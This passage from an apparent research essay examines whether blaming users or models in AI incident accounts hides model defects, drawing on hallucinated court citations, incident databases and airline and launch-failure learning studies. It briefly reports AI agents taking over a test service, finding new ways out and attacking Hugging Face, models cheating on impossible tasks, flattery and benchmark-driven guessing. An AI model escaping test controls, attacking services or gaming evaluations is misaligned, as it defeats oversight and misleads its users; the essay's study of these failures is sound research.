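Hoffmann counted mechanisms, Allmendinger and colleagues recorded who had provided or deployed each system, and Richards and colleagues studied who responded. None of this work measures how often accounts of AI failures blame a person, an organization or the technology. We know of no study that does, although one may exist.

Such a study would have to count accounts rather than incidents, because people often explain the same incident in incompatible ways. For each account, coders would record the writer, the date, and any causes, responsible parties, and proposed changes, allowing for several answers or none. Two coders should label the same accounts separately to see how often they agree, since much of the blame is implied. For example, a report that an engineer "had broader permissions than expected" could be a criticism of the engineer or of whoever granted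 the permissions.

Labeling how blame is assigned across a whole database is feasible. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label all 9,001 incidents, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100. Labeling blame requires more interpretation than their labels did, so agreement would probably be lower. Researchers would also want to check that the model's labels didn't favor its own developer over competitors.

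Finding a fair sample is harder, because press coverage would bias the result in several ways. Mengesha and colleagues describe the stages an event must pass through to reach a database, including recognition by somebody that it was an AI failure. If a company attributes an outage to an employee's mistake without mentioning that an AI agent was involved, the event will probably not get in. A count based on these databases would therefore miss many of the cases in which people were successfully blamed instead of the AI, and would overstate how often the technology is blamed.

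Other biases could work in the opposite direction. Journalists depend on spokespeople for details, and spokespeople often point to a user or a supplier. Reporters prefer dramatic failures by well-known companies, and the databases contain mostly coverage in English. The number of articles about an incident is also an unreliable measure of attention. Richards and colleagues heard from one frequent contributor who stopped looking for articles when new ones no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out.

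*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists inconsistent attribution of causes among the known weaknesses of AI incident data. Counting these attributions could show whom people blame, but not whether they were right. To check that, researchers would need to compare the first explanations of incidents with the later findings of independent investigations. Most of the suitable cases so far are road crashes, in which the person nearest to the harm is a driver, and the results might not apply to chatbots or coding agents.

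## Does the choice of blame hide defects in models?

Researchers who learn about AI failures from accounts that blame a careless user may never examine the model. This worry is plausible but hard to test directly, because a defect that nobody has noticed won't appear on any list of defects. It rests on four premises, though, and there is some evidence about each:

1. Authors stop investigating when they reach a convenient cause.
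2. The people who make repairs fix the cause that the author named.
3. Databases and other records keep that cause and lose the rest.
4. Safety researchers decide what to study from those records.

If all four are true, a defect can easily remain after the postmortem, but if any is false, someone may still find it. For example, engineers might retrain a model even though the official account blames a driver, or researchers might find the fault in a laboratory without having heard of the accident.

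### Convenient causes and repairs

Authors often stop looking for causes too early. The Therac-25's maker blamed a switch it could redesign, and Amazon stopped at an engineer's permissions. But some authors go further. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal, and the NTSB published a detailed timeline of what Uber's software had done, even though it listed the operator as the first cause.

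The convenient target of blame also depends on the author. A customer such as Crane can blame his suppliers, a court looks for whoever broke a duty, and a company that already plans to retrain its model may be happy to blame the model. So even if authors generally stop looking for causes early, they won't always blame a person.

The evidence on repairs is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff repaired the service that their agents had taken over and restarted the tests, and the agents found new ways out. Uber and Cruise, however, corrected their software even though investigators and lawyers focused on people and management. Both controlled that software and had strong reasons to avoid a second accident. Crane had a strong reason too, but he could only restrict his tokens, not retrain Claude. Blame therefore seems most likely to determine the repair when the people making it cannot change the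 model.

### Invented citations in court

Judges are in the same position as Crane when a lawyer files a document full of cases that a chatbot made up. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The best-known ruling on them is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), by Castel, a federal judge in New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee, and his lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them. When the court demanded copies, Mata's lawyers supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented.

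Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, admitted he had looked for one of the cases and not found it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Judge Castel found that Schwartz and the colleague who signed the documents had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court had questioned them. He held their firm jointly responsible.

Castel had good reason to blame the lawyers, because federal rules make them responsible for checking what they file. He also described the model's output in unusual detail, calling the legal analysis in one fake opinion "gibberish", listing the nonexistent cases it cited, and attaching a copy. But he did not try to explain why ChatGPT invents cases, since his ruling did not require it.

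Many similar rulings followed. Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of decisions about hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Judges mostly responded with warnings, fines and compulsory training. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) observes that such sanctions don't address the conditions behind the problem, and quotes a judge who had concluded that lighter sanctions were not deterring anyone.

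Blaming the lawyers did not stop researchers from studying this defect in the model, and at least one paper drew on the lawyers' punishment. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention the $5,000 fine in their opening paragraph as a reason why hallucination matters.

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, which a model can't work out from a general rule. They assume that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in ordinary text. They then prove that, with high probability and under some further conditions:

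hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data − miscalibration − small corrections

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often new text will contain facts that the data lacked. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for such unseen facts. But it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous false claims, so when it states something that wasn't in the training data, the statement is usually false. If half of the facts of some kind appear only once, the model should get about half of its statements of that kind wrong.

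The theorem does not explain the kind of hallucination that led to Schwartz's fine, although the fine helped draw attention to hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same is presumably true of published court decisions, at least those that later judges cite. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because of their limited capacity.

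Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors in general. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. A model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting an even mixture of true and false ones, apart from usually small corrections.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove hallucinations. Most of the tests that developers compete on award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main tests are scored, because adding a few more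 tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Liu and colleagues measured how often models invent citations in the kind of legal document that gets lawyers into trouble. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but had risen to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Paid specialist tools don't necessarily solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that look up sources before answering.

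It is less clear whether the problem is now shrinking. Charlotin told Robert that he had logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That could be true even though GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, since Liu and colleagues tested nothing newer. But the recent figures are probably too low. If they cover the whole database, the other 944 cases date from before 2026. That is over 200 more than Charlotin had found by late December 2025, so he may well find more from recent months too.

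### Why this defect stayed visible

People can detect invented citations by looking them up, which they can't do for excessive flattery or an agent's failure to stop and ask when it should have. Anyone with access to a legal database can find that a cited case doesn't exist, and the other side in a lawsuit has every reason to check. Scientific references can be checked the same way, and Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, calls them a "uniquely verifiable object". Yin checked 111 million of them and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations.

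The evidence was also public, since courts publish their orders and anyone could ask ChatGPT similar questions to see whether it invented cases again. Repeated incidents also made carelessness a less convincing explanation, as they had with Tesla's collisions. By contrast, the evidence about Crane's agent is mostly in private logs, and repeating the task with the same files and permissions would be much harder than asking a chatbot for legal precedents.

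Another difference is that nobody had to deny the model's role to blame the lawyers. Schwartz's excuse was that ChatGPT had made the cases up, and Castel agreed that it had. But Amazon presented the person and the model as alternatives when it called the Kiro interruption "user error, not AI error". Such an account seems much more likely to hide a defect, because a reader who accepts it has no reason to examine the model.

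Invented citations are a limited counterexample because researchers already knew that language models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2020 that classifies the errors. The court cases show that a well-known, easily checked defect can attract research while judges blame people for its effects, but not that researchers would have discovered an unfamiliar one.

### What the records leave out

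Even in these cases, the records identify the person but often not the model. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. She could determine or estimate the size of almost every firm, and found that about 90 percent had no more than 25 lawyers. But the AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. In 18 of those it was some version of ChatGPT, which doesn't help much, because the versions that Liu and colleagues tested differed so widely. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also found that in most incidents no particular model was identified.

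The database Charlotin maintains still rarely named the AI tool in early May 2026. Of its 50 newest entries, only four did, and one of those read "Claude or ChatGPT". Most of the others were marked "Implied", meaning the court had inferred the use of AI. One lawyer had said that viruses and malware on his computer were to blame. Liu and colleagues could not have learned from such entries which models were improving, so they had to run their own experiment.

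The AI Incident Database has a similar gap. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on models trained by others, and surveyed another 86 about the failures that concerned them. Two researchers then sorted 874 incidents from the database into the same categories, allowing more than one per incident.

| Concern | Developers who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
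|---|---|---|
| Content of the original training data | 96% | 0.5% |
| Content of data used for further training | 97% | 7.6% |
| Reliability and robustness | 87% | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 81% | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 27.7% |

The first row shows only four incidents involving training data. Gao and colleagues say the count is low because the database records what users experience. If faulty data made a model unreliable, the incident would probably count only as a reliability failure. This explains the low count better than the idea that developers worry too much about training data.

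These results support only part of the premise about records. Half of the incidents involve unreliable behavior by an AI system, so the database doesn't consistently list user carelessness in place of faults in the technology. A safety researcher could learn from it that a type of system fails often, but would have to look elsewhere to find out why.

### What safety researchers draw on

Poor records can mislead researchers only if the researchers use them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what researchers study, using 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing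 them before release.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers matched. Four papers in total dealt with moderating or filtering a model's output.

These percentages measure attention to certain topics, not to deployed systems in general. A paper about hallucinations may describe a laboratory experiment, and a study of real users may contain none of the search terms. The search also missed anything the companies kept private. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies hold detailed logs of how people use their models, while outsiders have to study incidents "after they spill into the press" or rely on a few released collections of chats.

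The findings count against the premise that safety researchers work from incident records. If most of them study models in laboratories, a misleading database entry won't distract them much. A researcher who has never read a postmortem may still discover, by giving agents impossible tasks, that they cheat. But laboratory researchers have to think of the right test first. OpenAI, for instance, had no required test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update. Accounts of real failures can suggest tests that nobody has thought of, but only if they describe what the model did.

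Commercial interest may also determine which defects get attention. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and found that the universities had published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall. On accuracy, which included hallucinations and coding errors, the universities had 28 papers and the companies 24. On topics including flattery, persuasion and reward hacking, the universities had 16 and the companies 6. Customers notice when a model gives them false information, and may switch to another product. They are less likely to complain about a model that flatters them, so its developer may have less reason to investigate.

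### Learning from failure in other industries

In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), the American business theorist Chris Argyris described how an organization can keep correcting errors without learning much from them. He called this single-loop learning and compared it to a thermostat that turns the heat on whenever a room gets too cold. A thermostat that could also check whether its setting was right would be capable of double-loop learning, which means questioning the goals and assumptions behind the error.

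A developer who adds another hallucination test and trains the model until it passes is doing single-loop learning. Kalai and colleagues want developers to ask why the main tests reward guessing, which is double-loop learning. Not every repair has to go that deep, since a court can't wait for developers to agree on new tests. Argyris drew mostly on his work with managers and consultants, so he usefully describes how organizations avoid awkward questions but doesn't measure how much this harms them.

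Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan measured something closer to this in *Learning from Complexity* (2002). They compared the causes of each American commercial airline's earlier accidents and incidents with its later accident rate, using data from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier failures had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make people search more deeply, whereas similar ones encourage simple explanations such as blaming the pilot. The benefit was mainly limited to specialist airlines, while generalists learned more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology.

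Haunschild and Sullivan observed that varied causes went together with later safety, and they inferred that a deeper search connected the two. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI incident reports to list several causes, but the study did not compare airlines that blamed pilots with airlines that blamed equipment for the same kind of accident.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) uses records of orbital launch attempts from 1957 into the early 2000s to examine how an organization's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned.

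Rocket failures may be unusually easy to learn from, because a failed launch is obvious and the organization that built the rocket usually bears much of the cost. When ChatGPT invents a legal case, the user may not notice, and the court fines the lawyer. Madsen and Desai's results suggest that organizations can learn much from failure, but an AI developer may learn less if someone else bears the cost of its model's failures.

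### Whether blaming the model hides managers

The opposite worry is that accounts focused on the model hide decisions by managers. If someone attributes a failure to "misalignment", the developer may retrain the model and a database may record an AI failure without anyone asking who approved the release. This hypothesis depends on similar premises, except that regulators, courts and managers need the missing information as well as safety researchers.

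OpenAI gave much more detail about how its training had encouraged the agents that attacked Hugging Face than about why staff had let the test continue. Strauss and colleagues argue that many safety researchers treat the model as the source of risk and therefore neglect the commercial pressures on the company that sells it. They think this is partly because the field began with concern about human extinction. Their counts show little published work on commercial risks, but they can't show that ideas about extinction are the reason.

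Courts have been less willing to accept the model as an excuse. A German ruling held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, and the excuse also failed for Air Canada. Willison quotes a reasonable warning about the German case from the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who argue against letting businesses "hide behind the excuse of faulty AI".

An explanation of the model can also lead back to human decisions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, traces hallucination partly to how people score tests, and OpenAI's account of its rewards gave critics more evidence against the company. But such explanations don't always identify anyone in particular. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, yet it describes the scoring as a problem for the whole field. That may well be right, since companies compete on the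 same tests. An investigator interested in responsibility would still want to know who at OpenAI, or any other developer, chose to keep using scores that reward guessing.

Even when a diagnosis centers on the model, repairs aren't always limited to the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed both its training and its rules for responding to alerts. Incident records usually include the company's name but not the decisions made inside it.

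Missing evidence about management decisions and about model defects also requires different investigators. A court can demand emails and question witnesses years later, if somebody brings a case and the company has kept its records. To investigate a model, someone has to be able to run it, and developers often withdraw old versions. After a misleading account, management decisions may therefore be easier to uncover than model defects.

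### What a proper test would compare

Nobody appears to have tested whether the choice of blame changes what happens to a defect. Researchers could start with incidents involving models that outsiders can still run, and repeat the tasks to measure what each model does and how often. They would have to do this without relying on the published explanation, because authors may blame people more often when the model actually contributed less.

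The researchers would then compare incidents in which models misbehaved to a similar extent, but the first public account blamed a person in some and the model in others. To limit hindsight bias, the accounts would be classified by people who didn't know what happened afterward. After a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, the researchers would test each model's successor on the same tasks. If blaming a person hides defects in the model, the misbehavior should persist more often in those cases.

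The incidents would also have to be alike in severity, press coverage and how easily outsiders could check the failure. Otherwise cases with invented citations could distort the result, since they attracted attention for reasons that had little to do with how courts assigned blame. Including several developers would also help, because some probably retrain their models more often than others regardless of the postmortem.

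Testing the mirror hypothesis requires the same comparison with a different outcome. Researchers would record whether the company changed who could approve a release, how staff responded to warnings, or what it rewarded managers for. They would check whether such changes were rarer after accounts that blamed the model. Companies don't publish most of this, so researchers would need internal documents or interviews.

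An experiment could test the effect on repairs more directly. Researchers would give engineers the same logs and a randomly chosen summary that blamed the user, the company's management or the model. The engineers would then say what they would investigate and change. Any consistent difference between the groups would be due to the summary, because everything else would be the same. But engineers in an experiment don't have to worry about lawyers, customers or their next performance review, so the effect in real postmortems might be larger or smaller.

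Someone could learn whether safety researchers rely on incident records by taking a random sample of their papers and asking what prompted each one. A paper that only mentions a lawsuit in its introduction, as Kalai and Vempala's does, might have been written even if the lawsuit had not happened. The sample would be more informative if it included tests that companies run before release, since a developer can learn from an accident by adding a test without publishing a paper.
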